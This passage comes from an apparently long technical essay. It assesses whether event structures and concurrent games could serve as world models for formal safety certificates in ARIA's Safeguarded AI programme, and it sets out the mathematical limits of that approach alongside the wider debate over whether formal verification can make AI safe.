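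Winskel also obtains "a form of" open game, a model of strategic decisions that can be connected to other such models. He adds another game whose configurations list the players' possible policies, such as a cautious policy and a bold one for an operator. He gets equilibria only in a variation that adds payoffs. In an equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to change policy.

Strategies are more general than lenses because they can describe exchanges that continue for many rounds and change pattern along the way, whereas a lens goes forward once and back once. A modeller who needs only lenses could avoid most of the difficulty of concurrent games.

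The whole theory of strategies may also fit into Myers's framework as a systems theory. Libkind and Myers construct a systems theory from any double category with a suitable parallel composition, and its systems are the arrows out of the empty interface. Winskel shows that strategies form a double category in a slightly weakened sense, and a strategy in a game A is the same as a strategy from the empty game to A. A world model written as a strategy in A would then be a system with A as its interface. This is an inference from the two papers, and it would still need a check that parallel composition obeys all the required laws. Symmetry might cause trouble, since Paquet and Winskel's general model has a third level of structure that a double category lacks, though the more restricted "thin" games need only two levels.

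### What a certificate would need

Other TA1.1 projects supply proof methods that could be applied to a finished model. Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham leads one on supermartingale certificates, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford leads SAINT, on the formal certification of AI agents. A supermartingale certificate assigns a nonnegative number V to each state, with V at least 1 in every unsafe state, such that V never rises on average whatever the controller does. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the initial value of V. For the tank with independent faults, a natural V is the worst-case chance of overflow from the current configuration, which starts at 0.004 and becomes 0.04 if the valve sticks. With probability 0.9 the valve never sticks, but the model has no event to mark this, so V stays at 0.004 in that case. The average of V therefore rises to 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9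 × 0.004 = 0.0076, and the certificate fails even though the tank is safe. Adding an event "valve holds", which excludes sticking and reduces V to 0, brings the average back to 0.004. An event-structure model would need explicit events for good outcomes as well as bad ones, probabilities for each next step, and either a rule for ordering concurrent events or a V that works in every order.

### Shared mathematics and joint work

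The teams have met. The mathematician John Baez, who chose not to join the programme, reported on a meeting of about 50 of its researchers in Bristol in August 2025. In a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Matteo Capucci, who leads a TA1.1 project on the logic of specifications, described the teams' common product as a toolkit for modelling and verification. He wrote that much of it combines things that already exist, and that the novelty is mostly in "doing all of it at once".

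DOTS was the obvious candidate for a common language. David Corfield, a philosopher with his own TA1.1 project, described it as central to the programme's approach in a February 2025 talk, *Category-theoretic systems theory*. Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms. According to Baez's Azimuth post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the plan narrowed in November. All but a few teams were cut off from the main project and free to do as they liked, while those few concentrated on software for programming with category theory, on DOTS and on example applications.

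Baez's account is second-hand, and he apologised in advance for errors. The account is compatible with ARIA's promise to the theorists, since a team can keep its grant without contributing to the common language. Baez expected Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others to write a 300-page description of the system by September 2026.

There is good evidence that some of the teams cooperated. ARIA's early summaries list Owen Lynch on both Myers's team and Staton's, and Baez thought that Lynch and Hadzihasanovic would build the categorical software together. Myers names Capucci as a collaborator in his slides, *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*. Wang connected Myers's framework to Liell-Cock and Staton's named choices, but he was at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and is not on ARIA's list of project leaders.

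For event structures, the only evidence of a connection is shared mathematics and earlier contact. Baez does not mention event structures in his accounts of the two meetings, and there is no known joint paper by Kavvos's project and another TA1.1 team. Winskel's papers with Gambino and Staton predate the programme, though his 2018 paper with Gambino is on the category theory behind profunctors. In March 2022 Winskel presented his work on lenses and optics at the Topos Institute, whose British branch now employs Myers. In the paper on that work, he thanked Capucci for discussions.

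## Does concurrency semantics suit formal safety guarantees for AI?

Nobody appears to have publicly debated whether event structures suit AI safety. The nearest discussions concern the programme as a whole. Commenting on Baez's post about the Bristol meeting, Capucci called the programme "next-gen control theory" and gave electricity balancing as an example. In *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, sent to a mailing list about guaranteed-safe AI, Dougherty (2024) asked whether existing version-control tools would be good enough for world models. People have argued more sharply on the Alignment Forum about whether formal proofs can make AI safe at all. Anyone assessing event structures has to combine that argument with what Winskel and other concurrency theorists have written for their own purposes.

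### What causal models offer

In *Events, Causality and Symmetry*, a proposal for a large research project, Winskel complained that the usual account describes a parallel program as one global sequence of interleaved actions. This obscures the local dependencies between events, which often matter most to the people who design and analyse the system. One of his examples is security protocols, whose designers use encryption to ensure that one event can't happen without another.

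Suppose a substation opens a circuit breaker only after an operator signs the command. In an event structure, the signature is a cause of the opening, so every configuration that contains the opening also contains the signature. A reviewer can confirm this from the single arrow between the two events, whereas with a list of sequences they would have to check every sequence. This kind of property also matters when many AI agents act at once and some of their actions need approval. The arrow represents an assumption about the cryptography, which is false if an attacker can forge the signature.

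Explicit causes also help after something has gone wrong. *Semantics of Reversible Concurrency* (Choudhury, 2026) uses event structures to describe debuggers that run concurrent programs backwards. Rolling back an event removes it and everything that depended on it, but keeps the rest of the history. In the tank, rolling back the pumping removes the overflow but keeps both faults. Dalrymple wanted specifications to make a similar comparison with a controller that does nothing. However, rollback does not show what would have happened instead. If the controller had stopped, an operator might have started a second pump by hand.

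Games add an adversary, called Opponent. A bound that holds for every Opponent strategy covers an attacker who coordinates many devices, provided that the game includes everything the attacker can do. The bound also holds under composition, because when an engineer connects a new component, that component and its surroundings together form another Opponent strategy. However, the bound is cautious because it also has to cover opponents that nobody will ever build.

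Winskel conceded in the proposal that causal models lacked a comprehensive theory. Concurrent games have since supplied much of one, but he has warned that moving from sequences to partial orders brings "potential for undue complexity unless it's done artfully". This is a drawback for Safeguarded AI, which relies on people being able to audit the world model.

### Continuous values and continuous time

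The valuations in Winskel's basic theory can't handle real-valued quantities such as a tank's water level. If a sensor reading is normally distributed, it has probability zero of taking any exact value, so a valuation would assign 0 to every configuration that contains a reading.

Paquet and Winskel, in *Continuous Probability Distributions in Concurrent Games* (2018), solved this problem by working on two levels. The upper level has a separate event for every possible reading, and these events exclude one another. The lower level has a single event, "reading", and a map sends all the upper events to it. They then use measure theory to assign probabilities to intervals and other sets of readings instead of to single readings. The lower level stays small enough to draw and shows the order of events.

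In their example, a program receives a number r from its environment, draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation 1, and reports whether that number is at most 0. Opponent, the environment, supplies r, so r has no probability. For each r, the program, as Player, answers yes with a definite probability, which is 0.5 if r is 0 and about 0.02 if r is 2.

They built their programming language as a proof of concept, and it is very restricted. A program can use each variable at most once, so it could not compare one reading of the water level with two different thresholds. The language also has no instructions for observing data and drawing inferences from them.

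Time is the bigger gap for physical systems. The values are continuous, but the events are discrete steps, and the model doesn't describe continuous change between them as a differential equation would. A modeller could treat each delay as another random number and compare two delays to decide which event comes first. This works if both events belong to the same side, but if one belongs to the controller and the other to the world, the model has the kind of race that Winskel excludes from probabilistic strategies. His proposal listed both probability and time as things to add, but concurrent games have got much further with probability. ARIA's stochastic Petri nets or Myers's framework would be a more natural place to start for a power grid.

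### Systems that run indefinitely

Since every repetition is a new event, a controller that never stops has an infinite event structure, however short its program. For a specification without probabilities, any accident that can happen still appears in some finite configuration, because each event has finitely many causes. Software that checks Petri nets by unfolding them can often stop early, because a net that returns to an earlier arrangement of tokens can only repeat what it could already do.

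Probability takes away much of this advantage. Suppose each filling of the tank independently has a 0.004 probability of overflow. The probability of at least one overflow is about 0.008 over two fillings and about 0.012 over three, which exceeds the limit of 0.01. Over 1,000 fillings it is about 0.98. The specification therefore has to state how many fillings it covers, whichever formalism the modeller uses.

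Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the paper that set out the general approach behind the programme, and Nora Ammann repeats it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Operators would deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down or put it in a safe mode unless it passed verification again. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still add up. If five hundred certificates covered two fillings each, every certificate would meet the limit, but the tank would still have a 98% chance of overflowing at some point. Renewal lowers the total risk only if the operators learn something between periods and act on it, for instance by repairing a valve.

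### One event with two possible causes

Backup systems expose a subtler weakness. Suppose an intruder can open either of two doors, and an alarm should ring in either case. Each door has a sensor that works with probability 0.9, whatever happens at the other door. The strategy must contain two mutually exclusive versions of the ring, one for each door, as it must for any response to either of two moves.

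Now the intruder opens both doors. Winskel's independence rule means that opening the second door can't change the probability that the first sensor rings the alarm. But the two rings exclude each other, so they can't both have probability 0.9, because the total would be 1.8. The modeller has to reduce them, for example to 0.5 each. An intruder who opens only one door then escapes half the time in the model, but only a tenth of the time in reality.

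de Visme and Winskel (2016), in *Strategies with Parallel Causes*, found the problem using two watchers who never fail. Player should always win their game, yet the best strategy an ordinary event structure can express wins only half the time against an Opponent who picks one of two moves at random.

The error in the alarm example is on the safe side because it makes the alarm look worse than it is. The same error would be dangerous if the shared event were a harm. For example, an attacker might be able to send the same destructive command through either of two networks, and reducing the probability of each route would make the system look safer than it is. A modeller could avoid this by treating the command as a different move on each network, but anything the command can trigger would then also need two versions.

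An older generalisation, general event structures, lets one event have alternative causes. It fails when the modeller hides events, as composition requires. In de Visme and Winskel's example, event e can follow either from b and c together or from d alone, and a and b exclude each other. If a and e have both occurred, d must have occurred too, because a rules out b. This remains true after the modeller hides b. But the histories {c, e} and {a, c} are both possible, and both are contained in the possible history {a, c, d, e}. A general event structure would therefore have to allow their union, {a, c, e}, which is impossible without d.

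They fix this by returning to an ordinary event structure whose events stand for causes, and adding an equivalence relation that marks which causes produce the same event. "Ring because of door one" and "ring because of door two" can now belong to the same history and still count as one ring. Each sensor keeps its probability of 0.9, and if the sensors fail independently, the alarm rings with probability 0.99 when both doors open. Hiding and probability both work, and strategies compose properly again.

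An extension answers the objection, but it is one more to learn. Paquet and Winskel's work on continuous values and their later work on symmetry both start from ordinary event structures. A model with backup sensors, real-valued readings and interchangeable repetitions would need all three extensions to work together.

### Tools and machine-checked foundations

Petri nets are much closer to practical use. The software company HASH, which leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together on formal models, has built Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets that feeds into the programme's toolkit. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a funding page for a project led by Jade Master, reports that Petrinaut now uses the team's method for checking stochastic nets by random simulation. The team's next tasks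 include controlling the state explosion, so Petri nets do not avoid that problem.

Researchers have mostly checked separate pieces of event structure theory by machine. *A verified algorithm* (Bowles, 2017) presents a method for listing all event structures of a given size and shows how to prove it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. *Isabelle Formalisation of Original Representation Theorems* (Caminati, 2023) verifies theorems linking event structures to graphs from computational biology. Choudhury's work on reversibility has a version in Lean, another proof assistant. The Lean version's entry in the language's package index, *event-structures* (Reservoir, 2026), describes it as a formalisation of "some facts", and the June 2026 version is 0.1.0.

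Choudhury's definition uses conflicts between pairs of events, so it can't directly express a circuit that powers any two of three pumps but not all three. More importantly for safety guarantees, a checker for certificates about concurrent strategies would need exact definitions of composition, hiding and valuations, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate every certificate the checker accepts. Paquet and Winskel list formalising concurrent games in a proof assistant as further work. This may be the easiest gap to close, since the definitions are already written down and ARIA expects AI to make formal proof far easier.

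### When the model is wrong

Better mathematics would not remove the objection that a proof applies only to a model, which may be wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises this objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, using the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as one example. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The proof did not cover a defective transistor, let alone the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

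Dickson thought the most worrying threats were the hardest to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, modellers would have to simulate a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but much less with models and measurements.

Ammann replied that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that allows any temperature below 50 is right whenever the real temperature stays below 50, and nobody has to predict the exact value. For the virus, she suggested checking each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and rejecting any virus that might get into those cells. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. She accepted that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots,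 or to systems that depend on what particular people do.

Her virus example shows how hard it is to be sure of soundness. The check is enough only if a sequence has no other way to do harm, and Dickson had already mentioned that someone could insert it directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Ammann's method doesn't need a precise model, but it does need a complete list of routes to harm, which is much easier to produce for a valve than for a genome.

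Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, commented under Ammann's reply that the whole agenda was "vaporware". He doubted that anyone could build an over-approximation that was both sound and useful. He also thought that monitoring a deployed system, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last criticism goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, which monitoring tests.

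But monitoring can be a slow and risky test. In the version of the tank with correlated faults, both faults occur together in 4% of fillings, so operators would wait 25 fillings on average for the first coincidence. If the controller kept pumping, there would then be an 80% chance that the tank overflowed, so they would probably learn about the correlation from an accident. To find out sooner, someone would have to test the alarm whenever the valve stuck.

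Event structures make some modelling errors easier to look for. Without probabilities, leaving out an arrow or failing to record that two events exclude each other only adds histories, so the model is still a sound over-approximation. Leaving out an event, or drawing an arrow that doesn't exist in reality, removes histories and can conceal an accident. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of the arrows and exclusions the modeller has included, and of missing events. Once the modeller adds probabilities, missing arrows become dangerous too, as when pumping strains a valve and the model omits that link.

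### Software as an easier case

The programme's turn to cybersecurity probably makes event structures a better match, though this is an inference and ARIA has not claimed it. Software runs in discrete steps, and much of it is concurrent. An attacker fits the role of Opponent well, because nobody can put reliable probabilities on what an attacker will do. Winskel's proposal noted that researchers had already used a form of event structure to verify multicore memory, one of the possible applications ARIA lists.

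The gap between model and reality is also narrower for software, because a program is already a formal object. Dickson accepts that verifying code is worthwhile. So does Hatfield-Dodds in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though he does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA points to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for formal verification in cybersecurity, but it does not show that engineers need event structures to verify software.

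Event structures might also be useful in the programme's own infrastructure. ARIA wants many AI agents to edit separate copies of a world model at the same time and merge their changes later. An event structure records dependence, independence and conflict between events, so it could represent which edits depend on earlier ones, which can go in either order, and which can't both belong to the merged version.

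Time is a problem even in software. ARIA's list includes scheduling with guaranteed limits on execution time, which needs a clock. Distributed systems also rely on timeouts. For example, a server that has received no message from another for five seconds may treat the other as failed. The timeout is caused by the absence of a message, but in an event structure only events can be causes. A modeller can use a sound over-approximation that lets the timeout happen at any moment, whether or not a message is on its way. A protocol that keeps its data consistent in this model will also do so with real clocks, but the model can't show that false alarms are rare.
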